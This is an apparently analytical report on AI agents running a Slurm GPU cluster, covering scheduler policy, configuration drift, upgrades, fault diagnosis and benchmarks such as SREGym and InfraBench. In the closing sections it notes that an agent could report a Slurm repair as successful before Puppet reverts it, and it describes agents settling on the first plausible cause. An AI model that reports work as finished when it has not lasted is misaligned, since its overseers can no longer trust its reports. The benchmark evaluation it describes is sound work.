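| The student requests four | Slurm accepts the job | The refusal above had some other cause |
| The student submits two four-GPU jobs | The second waits, with the per-user limit as the reason | Slurm is not adding up the student's jobs |
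| A one-GPU job tries to use every GPU on its node | It can reach only one | Device confinement is off |
| A doctoral student requests five GPUs | Slurm accepts the job | The limit covers too many people |

The four-GPU request is necessary because the first test can pass even when no limit is in place. If the cluster uses an older method of allocating resources, Slurm rejects every job submitted with the `--gpus` option.

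SchedMD states that lowering a limit does not cancel running jobs, so the change is safe for them. Queued jobs keep the quality of service they were submitted with, so the agent has to change it on those as well. At noon on 16 March, a timer should restore the old settings. The agent must not clean up by deleting and recreating the students' database records, because deleting a user's record makes Slurm immediately cancel all of that user's jobs.

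### Managing configuration across forty machines

If the agent only types these commands, nobody has a reliable record of how the cluster should be configured. Configuration management tools such as Ansible and Puppet read a written description of each machine's correct state and change whatever doesn't match. Temple University's *Installing and configuring prerequisites* uses Ansible to specify, among other things, that every node has a user called slurm with user ID 962, a copy of the MUNGE key that only its owner can read, and a running MUNGE service.

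The first run creates the user. A second run changes nothing because the user already exists, so an agent can safely repeat the whole procedure if three nodes were switched off the first time. A script that adds a line to a file would add another copy on each run. Repeatability still depends on how people write the description. Temple's description specifies the latest version of MUNGE, so a run in June may install a different version from a run in January. The guide's procedure also generates the key once, on the head node, and copies it from there. If the agent had each node generate its own key, no two nodes could authenticate each other.

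If somebody raises a partition's time limit by hand, the running system no longer matches its written description. This is called drift. The next configuration run restores the old limit, and users' long jobs stop starting for no obvious reason. Before applying any changes, the agent should look for such differences and find out whether each one is a mistake or an undocumented decision.

A trial run helps with this. Ansible's check mode and Puppet's no-op mode list the changes a run would make, without making them. If the agent means to edit one line on six GPU nodes and the list includes all 38 compute nodes, it should stop. A trial run can't show how the new setting will affect jobs, though, and it may skip steps that run arbitrary commands. Keeping the description in a version control system such as Git adds a dated history with a reason for each change, and makes the old text easy to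 restore.

The agent should then try the change on one node. On the forty-node cluster, it would copy the shared image, edit the copy, drain one compute node, start it from the copy and run a test job there. If that works, it can move the remaining nodes over in groups as they become free. But Slurm's main configuration file must have consistent contents on every node, so the agent should test changes to it on a separate small cluster of virtual machines.

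### Upgrading Slurm without losing jobs

SchedMD releases a major version of Slurm every six months and supports each for 18 months. An agent that began the unattended year on a new release could therefore finish it without a major upgrade, though it would still have to install security fixes. SchedMD's *Upgrade Guide* recommends the same order for both kinds of update:

1. Read the release notes, test the new configuration elsewhere, and back up the configuration, the saved job list and the accounting database.
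2. Upgrade the database program.
3. Upgrade the controller.
4. Upgrade the program on the compute nodes, preferably at the same time as the controller.
5. Upgrade the commands on the machines where users log in.
6. Rebuild any local plugins, then check that jobs start and finish.

The upgrade order matters because newer versions can process messages from older ones. Since version 24.11, each release has worked with the three major releases before it. Upgrading from an older release than those kills running jobs and loses their accounting records.

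Jobs can keep running during an upgrade, but only if the agent first raises the timeouts. Slurm's sample configuration allows a node to go 300 seconds without responding, so if an upgrade takes six minutes, Slurm may mark the node as down and kill its jobs. Converting a large database can take tens of minutes, and the service manager that normally starts the program doing the conversion may treat it as hung and kill it halfway, possibly losing data. SchedMD recommends starting the program by hand the first time.

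There is no supported way to reverse the upgrade once any of the new programs has started. Restoring the backups may recover the old version, but it erases the records of everything that happened after the agent made them. Ole (2022), writing on the Slurm users' mailing list, advises practising the database upgrade on a test server with a copy of the data.

Even with this guide, people find the procedure confusing. In *Can I update when jobs are running*, from January 2026, an administrator who had inherited a cluster quotes the guide and asks whether "downtime" means that all jobs must stop. An agent can read the guide faster, but a vague request could still lead it to upgrade Slurm by accident. EPEL, a popular collection of extra Linux packages, includes its own version of Slurm. If a professor asks the agent to "install the security updates", the ordinary update command could also replace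 the scheduler, unless somebody has set the package manager to ignore EPEL's version. Debian's package manager may offer to remove Slurm to resolve a conflict, and an agent that automatically answers yes would remove it.

### Accepting a new cluster

Before users depend on a new cluster, the buyer runs acceptance tests to check that it meets the specification. The agent can start by running `slurmd -C` on all 38 compute nodes, comparing the results with the order and counting the GPUs. It can then submit a short job to each node and one job that uses all of them.

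The next step is to test speed by running the same calculation on every node and comparing each time with the median. If 37 nodes take between 100 and 103 seconds and one takes 131, the slow node may have a blocked fan, a missing memory module or a wrong firmware setting. The agent can investigate the settings, but a person has to check the fan. Speed tests between pairs of nodes can reveal a bad cable in the same way. Storage tests need many nodes reading and writing at once, because a server that is fast for one user may be very slow for thirty. Running the cluster under heavy load for a day or two can then make weak parts fail while the vendor still has to replace them.

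The buyer also needs to know how the cluster behaves when something breaks. The agent should turn nodes off and on through their management controllers, restart the Slurm controller while jobs are running, and restore a directory from backup. It should save all the results. If a node seems slow six months later, they will show whether it has changed or was always slow.

### What agents have done on similar work

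Research on agents covers parts of this job. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 700 tasks from over 30 software projects in Java and Go. The 54 build and configuration tasks are the closest to system administration. In some, the agent must repair a project that no longer compiles, for instance because its components have conflicting versions. In others, it must move a project to a different build tool or add a plugin. The agent passes if the build runs without errors and, for the second group, the finished software also passes dedicated tests.

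Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness completed 51.9% of the build and configuration tasks, the best result of any combination of model and harness. The harness, which is the program around the model, made a very large difference. The same model completed 42.6% of the tasks in OpenHands, 29.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 5.6% in Aider. Tang and colleagues attributed 37% of the failures on these tasks to missing specialist knowledge, 33% to inadequate tools for checking the agent's work, and 23% to poor multi-step planning, such as fixing the first error and forgetting the rest.

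Agents did worse at monitoring, where they had to watch a running program and identify a problem, such as a memory leak, that became visible within 5 to 15 minutes. The best score was 20.6%. In 37% of the failures, the agent took a single reading when it needed to keep watching. No agent completed any task that chained building, monitoring, repair and testing together.

These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, because Claude Sonnet 4 and the other models tested all date from 2025. The tasks also differ from running a scheduler. Repairing a build in a private container resembles installing the chemist's software package, but not changing a limit while 40 people have jobs in the queue, because a failed attempt in a container harms nobody. Failed attempts are also harmless in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks whose format DevOps-Gym adopts.

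*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues) tests something closer to configuration management. In each task, a model must modify existing code that describes a set of cloud resources, following an instruction in ordinary language, and automated tests check the result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 34% and DeepSeek R1 solved 24%. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures are also historical. An agent would do similar work on Ansible files, editing part of a written description without breaking the rest. But the benchmark doesn't test the riskier half of the work, which is applying the change to machines in use. InfraBench, which includes tasks on Slurm drift and on deploying the Ceph storage system, is closer to a cluster administrator's work.

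The most relevant software comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a large operator of supercomputers. In *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) used agents based on Google's Gemini to set up four scientific programs: LAMMPS, AMG, Kripke and Laghos. One agent wrote the recipe for a container, which packages a program with everything it needs. Another wrote the file that runs the container on Kubernetes, a system that places containers on a group of machines. A third adjusted the settings for speed and chose among 21 types of cloud machine. When a step failed, a debugging agent summarised the error and the responsible agent tried again, usually up to ten times.

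The agents got all four programs running on one node but needed help with Laghos, which depends on three libraries that work together only in particular versions. They could not build it within ten attempts, but succeeded every time once a person specified the versions and the limit on attempts was raised. LAMMPS was the easiest and usually took fewer than five attempts. AMG reached a speed score of 1.60 billion when the tuning was left to the model, 1.42 billion when a human-written function gave the model hints, and 80 million when the model had to follow such a function exactly.

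Sochat and Milroy then had the agents run LAMMPS, AMG and Kripke on increasing numbers of nodes. They wanted 32 but could get only five machines of the right type. LAMMPS went from 0.74 million atom-steps a second on one node to 3.16 million on five, which is close to the ideal fivefold gain. A person still had to confirm that the agents were reading the speed correctly from the output.

In the study, Sochat and Milroy asked for AMG2023, but the agents always built AMG2013. This mistake would be easy to miss on a real cluster because AMG2013 compiled, ran and reported a speed. However, its results on the test problem were not comparable with those of AMG2023. If the chemist had asked for the package, she might not have noticed the mistake until a reviewer pointed it out.

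The agents also had much less power than a cluster administrator. They filled in configuration files, and ordinary software checked the files and ran the commands. Kubernetes was already working, no other users shared the machines, and the software could delete a failed run and start again. The study is good evidence that agents can install and tune difficult scientific software with some expert help, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can run the cluster's scheduler.

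This would be fairly cheap to test. A head node and nine virtual compute nodes could run Slurm with simulated users and a full queue. The tester would leave one student out of the database, switch enforcement off and ask the agent for the four-GPU policy in the professor's words. The score would depend on whether the right students hit the limit, whether every running job survived and whether the policy ended on time. SchedMD's public documentation covers all the Slurm settings involved, so a capable agent should be able to find them. It would be harder for the agent to notice that a command had succeeded but changed nothing, which requires submitting a job that ought to fail.

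## Finding the cause of a fault

A fault usually begins with only a symptom, unlike a request, which at least describes what somebody wants. Suppose that on Monday morning the queue lists six of the 38 compute nodes as not responding. All six are in the same rack, and none of them accepts jobs.

The agent could restart the stopped nodes at once, and that might work. But a restart would not show whether they will stop again on Tuesday, or whether the other 32 nodes are about to stop too. To predict that, the agent has to find the root cause, which is the original fault that produces the visible symptoms.

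### Six nodes in one rack

To diagnose a problem, the agent lists the faults that could produce the symptom and estimates how likely each one is. It then runs the easiest check that would distinguish between the most likely faults, updates its estimates, and repeats until one explanation is likely enough to act on.

The shared rack suggests a network fault, because one dead switch would cut off every machine plugged into it. A clock error is also possible, since MUNGE rejects messages from a node whose clock is several minutes off. A hung file server can freeze Slurm's program on a node if the program needs shared storage, but a hung server would normally affect all 38 nodes. The agent might start with a 50% chance of a network fault, 20% each for the clocks and the file server, and 10% for anything else, such as a crash. These are rough guesses, but the method works as long as they are not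 far off.

The first check is a ping, a message that a machine's operating system answers automatically. It takes seconds and changes nothing. A node behind a dead switch would almost certainly not reply, but a node with a wrong clock or a frozen program still would. All six nodes reply. The agent multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of getting that result if the explanation were true, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

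| Possible cause | At the start | Chance that all six answer | After the ping | Chance of wrong clocks | After reading the clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network fault | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Clock error | 20% | 100% | 40% | 95% | 97% |
| Hung file server | 20% | 100% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Something else | 10% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |

The cause that the agent had thought most likely now has a probability of only 10%, and the agent considers the clocks and the file server equally likely to be at fault. It could test the file server by listing a shared directory from one of the nodes, but that command might hang too. Reading the clocks is safer, so the agent logs in to each node over SSH, with a time limit in case the login freezes, and compares the node's time with the head node's. The six nodes' clocks are between six and nine minutes behind.

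For any two explanations, the update is one multiplication:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance of the result under the first ÷ chance under the second)

Before the check, a clock error and a hung file server were equally likely. The clocks were wrong, so the odds are now 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or about 48 to 1, in favor of a clock error. If the clocks had been right, the probability of a hung file server would have risen to about 64%, so the check was worth running whatever the result.

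The agent still has to explain why the clocks are wrong and why only these six nodes are affected. Suppose the logs show that the rack lost power on Saturday. A month earlier, someone had mistyped the time server's address while editing the shared image, and these six nodes were the first to start from the new image. With no time server to correct them, they relied on their own hardware clocks, which had drifted. Resetting the six clocks would be a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not it removes the root cause. Jobs would run again by lunchtime, but the other 32 nodes would still fail when they next restarted, because the mistyped address would still be in the image.

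An agent diagnosing a fault can leave the true cause off its list of candidates, run checks whose results would fit every explanation equally well, or keep its first guess despite the evidence against it.

### Planted faults in running systems

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this search. It contains 90 problems in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. In each problem, a small service, such as a hotel booking site or a social network, runs on Kubernetes, the container system that the agents in Sochat and Milroy's study used, and simulated customers send it requests. The benchmark then introduces at least one fault, such as a wrong network port, a missing setting, a bug or a disk that returns errors.

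The agent can read logs and performance figures, follow a single request from one component to the next, and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the service and reports that it has finished. Runs stop after 30 minutes.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the diagnosis against the true cause with nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about whether the agent found the right component, three about whether it described the right fault, and three about whether it got the extent of the damage right. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. A human expert who labelled 100 of the diagnoses agreed with the grader on 95. Ordinary software grades the repair by checking whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

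Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times without noise and three times with noise, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves. Two disturbances began every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. They tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, a specialist agent that some of the same researchers had built. Each cell below gives the success rate without noise, then with it.

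| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

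Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and mitigated it in 40.4% to 78.5%. The last column is lower because in many runs the agent did only one of the two. Agents repaired the service 68–89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22–62% of the time after a wrong one. Repairs after a wrong diagnosis occurred either because a standard remedy happened to suit the symptom or because the agent saw the fault persist and tried something else. Resetting the six clocks on the forty-node cluster would be a repair of this kind.

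Noise lowered the diagnosis score of every combination because the agents treated the first plausible oddity as the fault, as the records of the runs show. In one problem, the front end of an online shop had lost a setting it needed to send requests. In every run, Stratus and Claude Code blamed something else, such as a low memory limit or the tracing system, and never looked at the front end.

In another problem, somebody had set an invalid password on a database, and a component that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, even though they had already seen that the network connection to the database worked but the login failed. That result pointed to a wrong password rather than a memory shortage. In one run, the agent listed the password as a hypothesis several times and still chose memory.

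### Faults in lower layers and in combination

Most of SREGym's problems resemble those in older benchmarks and involve a single fault in the application. Thirteen are new types of failure that originate in the operating system or hardware, or have several causes at once. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 60.8% of runs on problems taken directly from older benchmarks, but in 28.2% of runs on the new types. The corresponding rates were 63.7% and 17.9% for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 57.8% and 15.4% for Codex.

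One of the thirteen simulates a disk that intermittently fails to read, which makes databases on the machine crash with an input/output error. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried it three times without noise, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or an application that handled errors badly. None suggested reading the operating system's hardware messages or the disk's health report, which would be among a cluster administrator's first checks.

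Other problems are metastable failures, in which a system stays broken after the event that triggered the failure has ended. In one, the hotel booking service gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. It handles 3,000 requests a second until a brief burst of processor load slows it down. Requests then time out and retry together, and the retries keep the system too busy to answer anything. These problems combine a bad setting in the application with a limit on processor or memory use that produces no error message. Agents usually found the setting but almost never found the limit, and no agent explained how the two interacted in any run.

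After a power cut, 38 nodes in a cluster can start together and all request the same image from the head node. If the requests time out and each node starts over, the head node may never finish sending the image to them all. Restarting the nodes in small groups would solve the problem, but an agent that examined one node at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

The size of the drop is uncertain because thirteen problems with three runs each give only 39 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 28.2% of them without noise and 48.7% with it. It is hard to see how noise could have helped, so much of that difference is probably chance. The evidence that there was a drop is more convincing, since all three of the stronger combinations fell by at least 30 points when there was no noise.

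### A perfect score on seventeen faults

Newer models have done far better, at least on part of the benchmark. In October 2026, Cognition released a version of its coding agent Devin for handling alerts. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version found the cause and repaired the system in every run on SREGym-Lite, with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition ran this evaluation itself. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists a perfect score for another agent, CloudThinker, with GPT-6 Astra.

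SREGym-Lite is a curated subset of 17 of the full set's 90 faults. The caption to Cognition's results gives the number of faults but does not name them, and Clark and colleagues describe only the full set, so the perfect score does not show that agents can now diagnose a failing disk or a retry storm.

The 17 faults in the subset seem at least as hard as the average fault in the full set, unless the test conditions also changed. Claude Code scored 45.1% on the subset with Claude Sonnet 5, but 60.7% on the full set with the older Sonnet 4.6. The best published scores for other models on the subset were 76.5% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 85.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 94.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. All of these models reached Devin's users between July and October 2026, so scores improved very quickly.

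Seventeen faults is also a small sample. An agent that fails on one fault in six would still solve all 17 about 5% of the time. Because the best agents have completed the benchmark, it also can't rank them any further, which makes it less useful for forecasts.

Cognition describes production work more cautiously than its headline suggests. Rachleff and colleagues write that agents investigating real incidents still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. Devin Oncall therefore runs a second agent alongside the first to check its recent reasoning and results for specific mistakes, such as treating a correlation as a cause, dismissing contrary evidence or confusing a trigger with the underlying problem. If this reviewer can reliably challenge the first agent as a colleague would, it removes one reason for keeping a person in the loop. The announcement does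 not separate the reviewer's contribution from that of the newer models.

### Scoring the diagnosis alone

Agents look much less capable on a second benchmark, *ITBench-AA* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests models, and IBM, which wrote the original tasks, launched it in May. It contains 59 incidents on Kubernetes systems, 40 of them public. The testers hold back the other 19 so that developers can't tune their agents to them.

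Each incident is a set of files recorded while the system was failing, including alerts, logs, performance figures and a map of the components. The agent searches these files with ordinary shell commands for up to 100 turns and then submits a list of the components that caused the incident. In one example, customers cannot reach a website. The alerts show when the failure happened, the logs narrow the problem to traffic at the front end, and the configuration files contain the correct answer, a network rule that blocks all of the front end's ports.

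The scoring is strict. If the agent misses any true cause, it scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components on its list that are true causes:

score = true causes named ÷ all components named

Suppose an incident has two causes. An agent scores 1 if it names both and nothing else, 0.5 if it also names two components that were not at fault, and 0 if it names only one of the causes. The published figure averages three attempts at each incident.

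When ITBench-AA launched, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took 31 turns on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview second with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 52.5%. The top score had risen by nine points in six months. In Jha's *ITBench*, the 2025 test from which these incidents come, agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios, but that figure counts resolved incidents and so isn't on the same scale.

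GPT-6 Astra solves all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite when it runs inside Devin Oncall, but it is not among the top three on ITBench-AA, so it scores 52.5% or lower there. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two benchmarks score answers. Suppose that, in the case of the blocked front end, the agent names the network rule but also blames the front end itself. That answer gets 50% on ITBench-AA. On SREGym's nine questions, it would probably lose one or two points and pass with seven or eight. A model that scores 56% on ITBench-AA may therefore miss the cause less than 44% of the time.

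Fault-injection tools created some of the incidents in ITBench-AA, and agents also lose marks for naming the tool as a cause. A real cluster has no such tool, so this penalty has little bearing on an administrator's work. The penalty for listing symptoms as causes is more relevant, because someone on site may replace a healthy part on the agent's instructions.

An agent also can't run new tests on a snapshot. On a live system, it can send a test request, restart a component or wait to see whether an error returns. With a snapshot, it has only the records somebody kept, which may not include the most useful evidence. In the example of the six nodes, recorded logs might show rejected messages, but the agent could not have checked a node's clock. Results also depend on the harness. Artificial Analysis and IBM run every model in the same simple program, while Cognition built one for the task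 that includes a reviewer.

SREGym is closer than ITBench-AA to a cluster administrator's situation, because the administrator's agent works on a live system and can have a good harness. ITBench-AA guards better against agents that have been fitted to the test, because its incidents are held out.

### What companies report from their own services

Every problem in both benchmarks has a fault with a known cause. When engineers use agents on real services, there may be no fault, or nobody may know its cause. Most published accounts of this use come from companies that sell the agents, and those companies chose which incidents to include.

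In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk given in London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running, says that Claude does not fix the company's incidents but is far better than people at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a burst of server errors and found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. These requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 that somebody had created in the same way. The errors were a side effect of fraud, but Palcuie would have reported them as a software bug and investigated no further.

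Claude had more trouble interpreting the evidence. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results from text that a model has already processed. When they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, and the graph shows requests to the processing stage doubling at the moment errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that traffic had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

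Both explanations predict that graph, so it should do little to favor one over the other. A count of requests arriving from customers would distinguish them, because losing the cache does not bring in new customers. An agent could make the same mistake on a cluster. If the file server slows down, jobs take longer and the queue grows. An agent that looked only at the queue might tell the professor to buy more nodes.

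A similar case at Amazon had a better outcome. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Errors on a new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% came from two groups of servers, while the remaining groups had no errors. That ruled out a general shortage and led to a hidden bug in another system. Checking which machines are unaffected also exposes the mistyped address in the example of the six nodes.

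The Kiro agent has 107 written playbooks, each for one situation, and reads only the one that fits the alarm. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook, which engineers review. For ambiguous cases, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. In one incident, the alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

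That diagnosis still left open whether a software bug or a change in capacity was to blame, and the engineer on call chose what to do. Reading made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, partly because of the nature of the work and partly because Amazon gave the agent read-only access to its accounts. The figure would be lower for an agent that had to make repairs. Still, it suggests that a cluster's agent could investigate under an account that cannot change anything, as a simple precaution, and switch to root only for the repair.

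Anthropic has since given Claude a larger role in a narrower area. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer explains that Claude is the first responder when the company's automatic code tests fail. After a colleague reported that about 44 tests on a new service were not running, Claude traced the problem to a feature that somebody had switched on that morning. Such failures often follow a recent, recorded change, which leaves few possible causes to check.

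The strongest claims of independent work come from Cognition's customers. According to Rachleff and colleagues, Devin handled half of the incidents at AngelList, an investment platform, from start to finish. It also found the right cause 3.5 times as often as the company's previous tool. That ratio is hard to interpret without the old tool's success rate. Devin would have been right 35% of the time if the old tool was right 10% of the time, but 88% of the time if the old tool was right 25% of the time. An executive at Reducto, another customer, says engineers mostly no longer get paged.

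Handling half of all incidents would be a large saving for a company with engineers on call. If the cluster must run unattended for a year, the other half matters more, because nobody is allowed to step in and diagnose them. Devin might have been able to finish some of them if its owners had allowed it to, so the 50% figure does not measure its limit.

### Slow nodes and other gaps on GPU clusters

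All of these systems are online services, but a cluster that trains neural networks has faults of its own. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys work up to November 2026 on using language models across the hardware and software behind AI. It found work on scheduling GPU clusters and diagnosing failed training runs, but saving a job's progress, dealing with nodes that lag behind and loading training data remain largely unexplored. It describes the results so far as a research agenda, not as evidence that models can replace infrastructure specialists.

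A lagging node, or straggler, shows why this gap matters for the forty-node cluster. When a training job runs on all six GPU nodes, they typically exchange results after every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest node. If five nodes finish in 1.0 second and the sixth takes 1.3, the whole job runs at 77% of its normal speed. The slow node still answers pings, its clock is right and Slurm lists it as healthy, so no alert goes off. The first symptom may be a student's remark that training seems slow.

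The list of candidates is long. A GPU may be overheating and lowering its own speed, a network cable may be dropping data, the shared storage may be delivering training data too slowly, or the student may have changed the program. The checks are also dearer than a ping:

| Check | What it separates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the temperature and clock speed of every GPU during the job | An overheating GPU from the rest | Seconds |
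| Copy the training data to the nodes' local drives and time 100 steps | Slow storage from slow computation | Perhaps half an hour, and disk space |
| Time a standard calculation on each node separately | A slow node from a slow network | The job must pause |
| Run last month's version of the program | A change in the code from a change in the cluster | GPU time, and the student's cooperation |

An agent should start with the checks in the first row, such as comparing GPU temperatures. If one GPU is 20 degrees hotter than its neighbours, the agent may only need a person to look at the fan. If the temperatures are normal, it has to decide whether further tests would reveal enough to justify interrupting the job. Saved results from the cluster's acceptance tests would help it decide.

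SREGym includes faults that slow a machine down without stopping it, but its applications are web services, not training jobs spread across GPUs. InfraBench comes closer to a physical cluster. Its twelve incidents include silent data corruption and restoring power through a management controller, and it also checks the state in which an agent leaves the system after a repair. A tester could easily add a straggler by capping the power of one GPU, which slows it without damaging it, and then ask the agent why training has slowed.

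## Finishing a repair so that it lasts

Suppose the six GPU nodes cannot open users' files, but the other compute nodes can. The GPU nodes reach the storage server over a second, faster network, and the agent finds that somebody mistyped the server's address on that network. One command gives the server's network card the right address, and the files reappear within seconds.

However, the command changes the address only in the running system's memory. The settings file on disk still contains the mistyped address, and the server reads that file whenever it starts. The fault will return after the next restart, perhaps months later, when nobody remembers the repair.

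### Four obligations

Getting the files back is one of four things the agent has to do before the repair is finished:

| Obligation | On the storage server | How the agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the service | Give the network card the right address | Open a file from each of the six GPU nodes |
| Make the repair durable | Correct the settings file, and the Ansible or Puppet description if one writes that file | Apply the description again and read the address; confirm it after the next restart |
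| Clean up | Remove the wrong address and any temporary firewall rule; close the ticket | Compare the server with notes made before the repair |
| Preserve data and other machines | Keep the file service running while the other 32 compute nodes use it | Confirm that the jobs running beforehand are still running |

A repair is durable if it survives a restart or a reapplication of the configuration. The surest test is to restart the machine, but restarting the storage server would interrupt jobs across the whole cluster. The agent should instead correct the file now and confirm the address at the next planned restart. It can test a repair to a compute node by restarting it, because it can drain and restart one node without disturbing the rest.

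### Twelve tasks with root access

InfraBench, which Gao, Yang and colleagues released in August 2026 and revised in October, comes closest to testing this part of the job. The agents have root access. Four of the 12 tasks run on clusters of physical machines, seven on clusters of virtual machines and one in a container. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of harness and model, and gave each three attempts at every task, typically with 30 minutes per attempt.

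Every attempt starts on a fresh system, and software checks the result afterwards. If an agent cuts off a machine or breaks a route, it loses the marks for the checks that then fail. If it does so much damage that the checking software cannot run, it scores zero and does not get another try.

Several of the tasks involve Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, or Ceph, which combines the disks of many machines into one storage system. For each task, the table shows the average score of all 18 pairs, the score of the best pair overall (Claude Code with Claude Fable 5), and the number of pairs that earned full marks on all three attempts.

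| Task | Average | Fable 5 | Pairs with full marks every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore power through a management controller | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 |
| Repair a Cassandra machine's network settings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Correct drift between a database and its connection pool | 0.93 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Remove a dead Cassandra machine | 0.92 | 1.00 | 15 |
| Reconcile Cassandra copies that disagree | 0.83 | 1.00 | 12 |
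| Repair a file server's slow disk array | 0.70 | 1.00 | 11 |
| Repair a degraded Ceph pool | 0.70 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Recover a hung Cassandra machine | 0.69 | 1.00 | 7 |
| Repair mismatched identities in a data federation | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Recover data from a database's log | 0.48 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Correct drift between Slurm and Puppet | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Install Ceph on seven machines | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1 |

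Every pair could turn a server back on through its management controller, an everyday job on a physical cluster. The score on the network task is weaker evidence that a repair will last, because the published list of durability checks includes none for that task. An agent that corrected the setting only in memory could apparently earn full marks.

### How a nearly finished repair scores 0.53

On ten of the tasks, the score gives more weight to checks that few attempts passed. The other two tasks are simply pass or fail. The formulas are:

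weight of a check = 1.1 − share of all attempts that passed it

score = total weight of the checks passed ÷ total weight of all checks

Suppose a task has eight checks. 92% of attempts pass each of the first seven, so each of those has a weight of 0.18, and together they total 1.26. No attempt passes the eighth, so its weight is 1.1. An agent that passes the first seven and fails the eighth scores 1.26 ÷ 2.36, or 0.53. If every check counted equally, it would score 0.875.

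A score of about 0.5 can therefore mean that the agent did nearly everything. Each check is weighted by how rarely agents pass it, not by how much it matters to users. An agent can lose more marks for a leftover text file that no agent deletes than for a file that nobody can open. Gao and colleagues have frozen the weights, so newer models will not change the scores already published.

Claude Code with Fable 5 had the best average, 89.2%, and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. Grok 4.5 in the Cursor harness came second with 84.3% and 27 perfect attempts. With only 12 tasks, the standard errors of these averages are 5.6 and 7.9 points, so the order of the top harness-model pairs could easily change on another set of tasks.

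In the published scores, three of Fable 5's eight imperfect attempts were on the Slurm task, three were on the identity mismatch and one was on each of the two Ceph tasks. Its attempts at every other task were perfect.

Gao and colleagues then sorted the checks by purpose. Across all pairs, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on durability and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes only from the Slurm task and the identity mismatch, so it shows a weakness on two problems rather than a general rate. The durability figure also comes from only two problems, the Slurm task and the disk array. The 91.5% probably overstates how often agents got systems working, because the checks behind it appear to leave out both Ceph tasks and the database log, which are among the hardest.

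### Slurm settings that come back

The Slurm task uses a head node and two compute nodes. Users need to run several jobs at once, but the configuration lets the scheduler hold only two. A settings file left over from maintenance also leaves Slurm's program on the compute nodes with too few resources. Puppet's description of the machines still contains the bad configuration.

The agent first has to raise the limit. *Increase MaxJobCount in slurm.conf*, a thread on the Slurm users' mailing list, quotes the manual's entry for this setting. The default is 10,000 jobs, submissions fail once the limit is reached, and a change takes effect only when the controller restarts. Most other settings need only a reload, according to Ubuntu's copy of the manual. An agent that edits the file and only reloads Slurm could therefore see the new limit in the file while the controller still uses the old one,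 which is the reverse of the storage server's problem.

The agent must then correct Puppet's description, or the next Puppet run will undo the repair. Lulla, in *How-To Customize slurm.conf on Crusoe Managed Slurm*, warns that one commercial service reverts direct edits to Slurm's configuration within seconds, so an agent there would quickly notice that its repair had not lasted. But Puppet normally applies its description only every half hour, so an agent could test its repair, report success and stop before the old setting returned.

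The checking software starts six jobs together. It forces a Puppet run and starts six more, then restarts the compute nodes and repeats the test. An agent that has repaired only the running system fails at this stage.

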